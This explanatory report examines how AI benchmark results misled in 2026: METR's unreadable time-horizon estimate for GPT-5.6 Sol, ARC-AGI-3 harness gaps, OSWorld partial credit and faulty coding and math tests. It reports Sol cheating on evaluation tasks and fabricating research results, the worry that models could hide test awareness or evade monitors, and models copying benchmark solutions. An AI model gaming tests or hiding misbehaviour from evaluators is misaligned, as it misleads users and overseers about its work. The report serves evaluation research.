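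Even the standard method depends on catching the cheating. If the reviewers in this example missed one of the three cheating runs and scored it as a success, the lowest estimate would rise from 5 hours to 16. The automatic monitor that METR used in November 2025 caught 95% of known examples of cheating, but a single miss can matter on long tasks.

METR had few long tasks to begin with, and dropping the runs in which the model cheated left it with no data on several informative ones. The model had cheated in all six attempts at each of those tasks. Estimating a horizon requires tasks near the limit of the model's ability. A success on a five-minute task doesn't help distinguish an 11-hour horizon from a 71-hour one, because a model with either would almost certainly succeed.

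Sol's 5-to-40-hour interval is narrower than the 5-to-66-hour interval METR had published with its estimate for Opus 4.6, so sampling noise doesn't explain why METR put Opus 4.6 on its chart but disowned the figure for Sol. The intervals don't include uncertainty about how to score cheating, which for Sol was larger than the sampling noise.

### What a buyer, a forecaster and a safety assessor need

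A company that plans to leave Sol working unsupervised should start from the 11.3 hours, since faked work has no value to a customer and may be worse than an honest failure. But the figure could be too pessimistic for jobs where the model has no opportunity to cheat. The company also needs to know how often Sol misbehaves in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cites OpenAI's system card, which found that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, Sol did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". This category is broader than cheating, and the rate was well above that of the previous model, GPT-5.5.

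Forecasters need figures that are comparable over time. METR has always scored cheating as failure, which is another reason to use 11.3 hours. But a consistent method can distort a trend if cheating becomes more common. At 11.3 hours, Sol was slightly behind Opus 4.6, which was more than four months older, and progress at the frontier seemed to have stopped. Switching methods for one model would have produced an equally doubtful leap. A forecaster would do best to treat Sol as a missing data point.

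A safety assessor needs to know the worst a model could do, so an estimate that is probably too low gives little reassurance. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with this in mind, counting its cheating as success and removing seven tasks that seemed broken. The resulting horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. METR projected that OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months, and judged a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

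The same check was useless for Sol because two of the three estimates were far above 20 hours. METR's earlier argument for safety covered nothing above that level, though METR had not said that danger begins there. The ability to get around a test's restrictions also matters for safety in itself, since an agent might use it against other controls.

Sol's cheating was easy to see, but a model that hid it better would have received a higher and apparently cleaner score. METR raised a related concern that future models might show less bad behaviour only because they had learned to evade detection. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that this could mean Sol was less aware of tests or that it was aware of them but didn't say so.

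### What METR relied on instead

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and fell short of "Critical" for AI self-improvement, the top level in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also put the model below "High", a lower level that METR's published conclusion did not cover.

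Outsiders could check very little of the benchmark evidence in June. METR did not name the scores it had seen. OpenAI had published only some scores, in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and promised to publish more when it released the model broadly. It had limited the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, so most researchers could not run their own tests.

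The published scores were at least consistent with METR's view. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 88.0, a difference too small to mean much. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the system card as showing a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 that still fell short of Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI called Sol "a step function better" than GPT-5.5. Both descriptions are compatible with METR's view, because a model can be much better than its predecessor without passing the best competitor.

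Cheating may also affect the substitute scores. In August, *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) described how a programmer reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a home-made harness, then discovered that Sol had started to cheat. That result came from a different set-up, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI's own score was inflated. But readers would need to know how OpenAI screened its runs, and OpenAI did not publish this for the scores on which METR based its conclusion.

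The trend is easier to check from METR's public data, but it can't settle how capable Sol was. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a horizon that doubles every three to four months would reach roughly 26 to 34 hours by late June. Those values lie within the intervals for both the 11.3-hour and 71-hour results. Using the trend as evidence is also partly circular. If METR judges a model normal because past progress was steady, it can't use that model as evidence that progress stayed steady, and it would be slow to notice a real break in the trend.

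Later results support METR's judgment. In November, using harder tasks, METR estimated the time horizon of the newer GPT-6 Astra at only about one working week. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. These tasks differ from the ones METR gave Sol, but both results are hard to reconcile with a horizon of more than 270 hours for Sol in June. The results are less useful for choosing between 11 hours and 71.

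### The terms of publication

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. It also said the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public.

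Still, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR's assurance about the review is credible, partly because the published result was embarrassing for OpenAI. But readers can only judge published evaluations, and an informal understanding would not prevent OpenAI from blocking a conclusion if it were determined to do so.

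METR gave practical reasons for accepting these terms. Developers can share technical details more freely if they know that an evaluator will not pass them on, and it is reasonable for them to check a draft for accidental leaks. METR also wanted to try methods of outside evaluation without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship. The access it got supports this position, because an evaluator who had insisted on full freedom to publish might never have seen Sol's chain of thought, which can help reviewers recognise cheating.

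The arrangement had also become routine. In August 2025, METR noted that its report on GPT-5 was the only one on its website that had needed a company's approval. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report had nearly identical terms that November, as did the Sol summary. After the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato said that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of it affected the conclusions. By November 2026, METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact the assessment, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

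METR takes no payment for this work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still depends on developers, who provide access and free use of their models and can refuse to invite it back. Control over publication remained contentious after the Sol evaluation. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

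### An unreadable number despite unusual access

Sol's time horizon was unreadable because of the model's behaviour and the shortage of long tasks, not because OpenAI withheld the model. OpenAI gave METR more access than an ordinary customer gets, and acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results in its system card. There is no evidence that OpenAI withheld a better estimate of the time horizon, so the failed measurement is not a case of obscuring progress.

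The case for information asymmetry is stronger for the evidence that replaced the measurement, because OpenAI and METR knew which other scores supported the conclusion and the public did not. METR's conclusion about Sol was probably right, but outsiders had to take much of it on trust. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

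More disclosure could have reduced that dependence, though it would not have made the time horizon reliable. OpenAI could have identified the scores it shared and explained how it treated cheating in them. METR could have published the number of cheating runs and their distribution across short and long tasks, if its agreement allowed. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had published a count, summarized OpenAI's assurances, and stated that it had not independently verified them. Readers got neither the count nor the assurances for Sol, the model whose results depended most on how cheating was scored.

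## GPT-6 Astra: two scores on the same puzzles

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of results for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The scores differ because the two harnesses gave the model different kinds of memory, whereas METR's three estimates for Sol differed because nobody knew how to score its cheating.

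ARC Prize is a nonprofit that builds tests of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The scores attracted attention partly because OpenAI's Greg Brockman greeted the release with "welcome to the AGI era", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

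### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games, each of which shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

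Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and used roughly the middle person as the human baseline. A model's score for the level is

(human baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so there is no penalty for thinking longer. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, and unfinished levels score zero. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game, a model that matches the baseline on the first four levels but doesn't finish the fifth scores 67%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, but it can't make up for unfinished levels.

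The final score is the average over 55 games that ARC Prize shows to models through the developers' systems but does not publish. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

A score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on a separate set of 25 public games.

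Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing 63% of the games perfectly and making no progress in the rest. The second is probably closer to the truth, because ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

### What the Provider Adapter changes

The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes in its visible replies, but the harness does not preserve its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that ARC Prize's official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 pictures fit within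 that limit, but one later level in the public games takes about 50 actions.

The 99.9% score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own system for managing the model's memory. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it.

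Better memory raises the score because a model that forgets what it learned needs more actions. Suppose a model takes ten actions to discover that one key rotates a bridge. If it keeps its reasoning, it can start planning a route. But if it loses the reasoning and its notes don't mention the bridge, it has to infer the rule again from the record of past moves or press the key again. Each extra press counts as an action, and the formula squares the penalty for extra actions, so a model that doubles its actions loses three quarters of the credit for the level. If it reaches the action limit, it gets nothing for that level or any later one.

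ARC Prize tested Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from compaction.

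The Standard column is also odd in that Astra did worse at low effort than with none. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, some of the thinking is private and is lost.

Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize reports single runs. The 99.9% is the best of six results between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the differences among them may be random. Repeating the tests would be expensive, since the twelve runs in the table cost about $360,000 at list prices. The Provider Adapter was the cheaper of the two harnesses because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to redo it. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) with the adapter.

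Sol showed the same effect as Astra. In July, OpenAI reported that retained reasoning and compaction had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter only six months after the benchmark's release, but it still has room to improve on the same games with the Standard harness.

### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test. Astra set a record on it by a wide margin without the adapter, scoring 62.7% compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol.

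Another reason the foundation started with a minimal harness is that it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who write software for it. In early tests, a harness researchers built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A developer free to choose any harness could build a specialised one and present the result as general ability.

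This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Taking that reasoning away tests the model under conditions that users of those products don't face. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the way the 99.9% score circulated, but notes that the adapter relies on documented features that any programmer can use.

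Giving every model the same interface may not treat them equally either. A model that does most of its thinking in private loses more than one that writes good notes, so the Standard score partly measures note-taking. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's July post was followed by a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface offered. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface.

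The adapter score is a poor measure of Astra's lead over its rivals, because better software may help them too. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently, and Nvidia may have designed its harness for these games. Still, the result suggests that Astra's lead over Opus 5 could be much smaller if both had the best software available. ARC Prize also cannot read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it has less insight into how Astra reached its answers.

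A researcher comparing developers needs the Standard score of 62.7%, because it measures how Astra compares with other developers' models when all of them have the same basic tools. The adapter score of 99.9% measures how well Astra can play with the memory that OpenAI designed for it. That makes it more useful to a company that plans to use Astra in Codex, or to a safety assessor who wants to know the most the model can do. Neither score is much evidence of how well Astra would do office work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the harness for each.

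### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

The same launch produced another pair of figures that are easy to confuse. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. The benchmark's paper, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), reports a best score of 20.6%, for Claude Opus 4.8. A reader who compared the two would conclude that computer use had improved more than threefold in about two months.

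OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the model files an expense claim on an old web portal. It must find the receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, react to a new email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The graders check the final result against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

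Evaluators can turn those checkpoints into an overall score in two ways. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas. If s is a model's score on one task, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks where s = 1) / N

A model that passes 26 of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints scores 96% under partial credit and zero under full completion. Small error rates can therefore greatly lower the full-completion score. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its partial-credit score would average 95%, but it would finish only a quarter of its tasks.

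XLANG Lab gives both scores for each model it tested. Snorkel AI helped develop the benchmark, and its results page, *OSWorld 2.0*, gives both scores for newer models, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
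| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, very high effort | 33.3% | 73.1% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not published | 72.6% | OpenAI |

Opus 4.8's partial score in the same run was 54.8%. So the scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between 20.6% and 72.6%. The other 18 points don't measure the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Astra either, because the two models were tested on different sets of tasks. XLANG Lab used all 108 tasks in the June release of the benchmark. OpenAI used the offline part of the August release, which has 82 tasks according to *RSIAgent*. Steel.dev, a company that tracks benchmark results, warns that the two releases also differ in their tasks and grading.

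Astra's partial score doesn't determine its full-completion score. Muse Spark 1.3 and Opus 5 have partial scores close to Astra's and finished 39% and 33% of their tasks, so a full-completion score in the thirties would be unsurprising for Astra. The two scoring rules can also rank models in opposite orders, as when GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but finished clearly fewer tasks.

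XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because full completion gives zero both to a model that achieves nothing and to one that forgets a final check, which can hide real progress on long tasks. But XLANG Lab made full completion its primary measure, and Epoch AI uses it for its chart of the benchmark. Full completion is also closer to what an employer needs to know before leaving a model unsupervised, because somebody would still have to find the one wrong amount in an expense claim that was 96% correct.

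### What OpenAI disclosed, and where

OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch page without mentioning a harness. Further down, a results table repeats the figure beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI explains that it used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and says the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote does not name the settings, give the 62.7%, or mention that the scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from the Standard harness.

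ARC Prize contributed to the impression. OpenAI's page quotes its president, Greg Kamradt, saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and effectively reached human parity. That result also came from the Provider Adapter, which the quotation doesn't mention.

The comparison in OpenAI's table is misleading because it exaggerates Astra's lead over Sol. It shows a gain of 92 points, while the Standard harness shows 55. OpenAI was in a good position to notice this, because five weeks earlier it had argued that Sol's 7.8% score understated what the model could do. If the two settings improved Sol's score on the unpublished games by the same factor as on the public ones, Sol would have reached about 22%, and Astra's gain would be about 77 points. Astra is far ahead of Sol on all of these comparisons.

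A fuller footnote would have solved this, and OpenAI wrote one for another test on the same page. Sol scored 5.5% on a recent set of software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI explained in the footnote that a limit on the number of turns had held the model back and that Sol had scored 11.5% with fewer restrictions.

Some journalists missed the distinction, including those at The Next Web, which later acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat. Others noticed it quickly. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the Standard score on launch day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported both figures from ARC Prize's post.

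The figure also changed shortly before publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. The change follows OpenAI's stated rule of reporting "the maximum at any effort", though picking the best of several single runs tends to favour lucky ones. OpenAI told Forlini that such adjustments are normal. It also revised several other scores after publication, some in its rivals' favour. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

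There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone about the harness. It had described the settings publicly in July, disclosed its use of a different harness in the footnote, and reported a score that ARC Prize had confirmed. But the table still obscured progress, because it made Astra's improvement look larger to anyone who relied only on the launch page. ARC Prize published both scores the same day, which did more to correct that impression than OpenAI's footnote could.

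OpenAI handled the OSWorld comparison better. It labels the row in its table "offline set, partial score" and names the release. In a footnote, it explains the offline set and says the OSWorld team reproduced Claude's result on it. All the scores in the row use partial credit, and Astra leads Opus 5 by only 2.4 points. OpenAI had also reported a partial score when it launched Sol, according to Steel.dev, so it did not switch to partial scoring to make Astra look better.

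In the main text of the page, OpenAI gives 72.6% as Astra's score without mentioning partial credit, and many readers will take it to mean that the model finishes nearly three quarters of its tasks. The page gives no full-completion score, although OpenAI could calculate one by counting the tasks with full marks in the same results.

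## Coding and mathematics tests that turned out to be faulty

Errors in a test's tasks make its scores unreliable, however carefully the harness and scoring rule are chosen. Between February and July 2026, reviewers found errors in a large share of the tasks in three widely cited tests: the programming tests SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the advanced mathematics test FrontierMath. Developers had been quoting SWE-bench Verified scores for about 18 months by then.

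### SWE-bench Verified and scores above 84%

Each SWE-bench problem starts from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The changed code must then pass every test in a set that the model cannot see. Most of the benchmark's faults come from these tests, because the project's programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not every possible correct one.

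OpenAI knew of this weakness when it created the Verified set in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people checking each problem, and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. In another 26, they checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had assorted faults.

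In one problem, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved every other problem would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scored 90% must have passed at least 32 of the faulty problems, which would need an explanation. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier and less than 3 points below 83.6%.

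Contamination is one explanation for such passes. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the software the problem was about.

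OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 problems in the set, changing its approach over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce parts of the original fix or description for some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem from its identification number alone. But OpenAI did not say how many problems each model remembered, so nobody can work out from the audit how many points of a model's score came from memory.

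A model can also pass a faulty test honestly, because a test that rejects many correct solutions may still accept some. For example, a model that knows a project's conventions may choose the same function name as the original programmer. The 83.6% is therefore not a strict ceiling. Even o3 may have occasionally solved some of the 82 problems, since OpenAI selected problems that o3 did not solve *consistently*.

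The audit may also have missed faults, because OpenAI did not examine the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Some of those problems may have unfair tests that o3 passed from memory. Leaving them out also meant that the audit tended to find faults that lower scores and miss those that raise them, such as tests so weak that they accept wrong code.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the test no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming ability. The evidence supports this for differences of a few points near the top, but is weaker for large gaps. A 30-point difference is 150 problems, nearly twice the number OpenAI found faulty, so it probably reflects some real difference in ability unless models had also memorised many of the sound problems.

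### How a model scored 80% on a test that was 30% broken

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. This harder test, released by Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would also use the new test because it gave a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

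OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents inspected these in more depth, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken.

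Yet the best score on the same 731 tasks was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%.

The two figures are compatible because some faults make a task easier. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions cause good solutions to fail. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two. Low-coverage tests, by contrast, check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

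The table shows how far this would explain the score if a model passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests, but failed all the other broken tasks.

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly through low coverage | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks the model passes | 561 (76.7%) | 551 (75.4%) |
| Tasks needed for a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes still unexplained | 26 | 36 |

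The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the reviewers thought would reject good solutions, unless the reviewers were wrong about some of them. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix. In February, OpenAI had found some contamination on SWE-bench Pro, but much less than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The model may also have copied solutions. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had looked up the solution in the project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

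These faults push scores in both directions, so nobody can tell whether 80.3% is too high or too low. The growth in scores is easier to interpret: the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of about 417 tasks. Even if that gain included all of the roughly 219 broken tasks, the other 198 or so, worth 27 points, would be sound. Some of the gain may also have come from copying, but faulty tasks alone can't account for the rise.

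### FrontierMath's corrected edition

Mathematics should be easier to grade than programming because a problem can have a single right answer. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's 350 problems for the test. Epoch AI, which runs it, keeps nearly all of them private, though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a grader checks the result. If the reference answer is wrong or the problem leaves out a condition, a model can reason correctly and still get no credit.

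Epoch AI had fixed a few such errors as it found them. In January 2026, it corrected one problem and one grading error in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It also found that a public problem was worded incorrectly and that several models had correctly answered it as written.

On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a wider, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected edition came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. These included 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4.

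Every model scored higher on the corrected edition, but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Scores from the old edition look far lower. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports scores of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI reported 52.4% and 39.6% for the later GPT-5.5 Pro. On a chart of all three models, the best Tier 4 score would more than double between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, partly because the model was better and partly because the test had been corrected.

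The size of each part is uncertain. If every faulty Tier 4 problem had rejected correct answers, the highest possible score on the old edition would have been 62%, and GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% would mean that it had solved 64% of the sound problems. If it did equally well on the corrected problems, Fable 5's lead would be 24 points instead of 48. The true lead is probably between those two figures, because some errors would not have changed every model's result.

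The same calculation for Tiers 1–3 gives a maximum score of 57% on the old edition. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% would then mean it had solved 91% of the sound problems. This part of the test may have been close to saturation in spring 2026, when it looked about half solved.

A trend is usable only if both old and new models have scores from the corrected edition. The old edition's scores were not all comparable either, because in November 2025 Epoch had increased the amount of text each model could use tenfold and rerun only some recent, high-performing models.

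### Who could find the faults, and who benefited

Anyone can read the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but three engineers had read and approved each one in 2024 without finding the faults. OpenAI's later reviewers could concentrate on the problems that o3 kept failing, which OpenAI had identified by having the model attempt every problem 64 times. That comes to 32,000 runs for the whole set, more than most outsiders could afford. OpenAI could also read GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which supplied some of the evidence of contamination.

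A developer also has a commercial interest in which tests stay in use. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, Codex rose from 65 to 76 overall and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. OpenAI published its audit the following month.

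That timing is weak evidence of a motive. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for its own reasons, and OpenAI had to admit that its own recommendation had been a mistake. Bias is more likely in what developers choose to investigate. A company has much more reason to ask why its model fails a test than why it passes one, so even honest audits can leave inflated scores unexamined.

Epoch repaired its test and published new scores, while OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Repairing SWE-bench Verified would have been less useful, because better tests can't remove answers a model has already learned. But OpenAI named only a few of the 82 faulty problems in its announcement. With a full list, outsiders could have recalculated older scores and kept a rough trend.

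### Automated audits

Outsiders can now do part of this work cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The researchers, from Duke University, Stanford University and the company Together AI, finished the study in May, before OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro.

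One AI agent downloads a benchmark and finds each task's instructions, tests and reference answer. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 in this study, reads those files and looks for mismatches. It must imagine giving the instructions to five competent developers who can't see the tests, and judge whether most would produce something the tests accept. Difficulty alone does not count as a fault. A fault is minor if a competent person could work out what the task wants with some effort, and major if even an expert could not. The agent must cite the files that support each finding.

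The system found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults affected 14.1% of coding tasks and 13.2% of mathematics tasks. Safety and alignment tasks had the highest rate, at 42.2%, and grading them is often more complicated than checking a number.

The results for the two SWE-bench tests can be compared with OpenAI's.

| Test | Faulty tasks, OpenAI | Major faults, Wang and colleagues | Only minor faults, Wang and colleagues |
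|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 82 (138 tasks examined) | 21 | 36 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 tasks | 200 to 249 | 85 | 142 |

The automated audit flagged 31% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, close to OpenAI's estimate, though it rated most of the faults as minor. In SWE-bench Verified, it found fewer faulty tasks than OpenAI had, despite examining all 500. One likely reason is that the audit behind both figures examined only the task files. When Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor records of models' attempts on eight benchmarks, it found more major faults on nearly all of them. On average, the audit without those records had rated only 53% of those faults as major. Developers keep such records for all their own runs, while outsiders depend on the ones that others publish.

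The automated auditor also makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If those rates held across all 168 benchmarks, about 19% to 23% of tasks would have a confirmed major fault. The true share could be higher, because the auditor misses some faults. With access to models' attempts, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix, and partly identified three more.

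An audit costs about $0.60 per task, or a few hundred dollars for a test the size of SWE-bench Verified. At that price, an outside group could check a test before adopting it, as CAIS might have done with SWE-bench Pro. But the method requires access to the questions, so outsiders could not have used it on FrontierMath's private problems.

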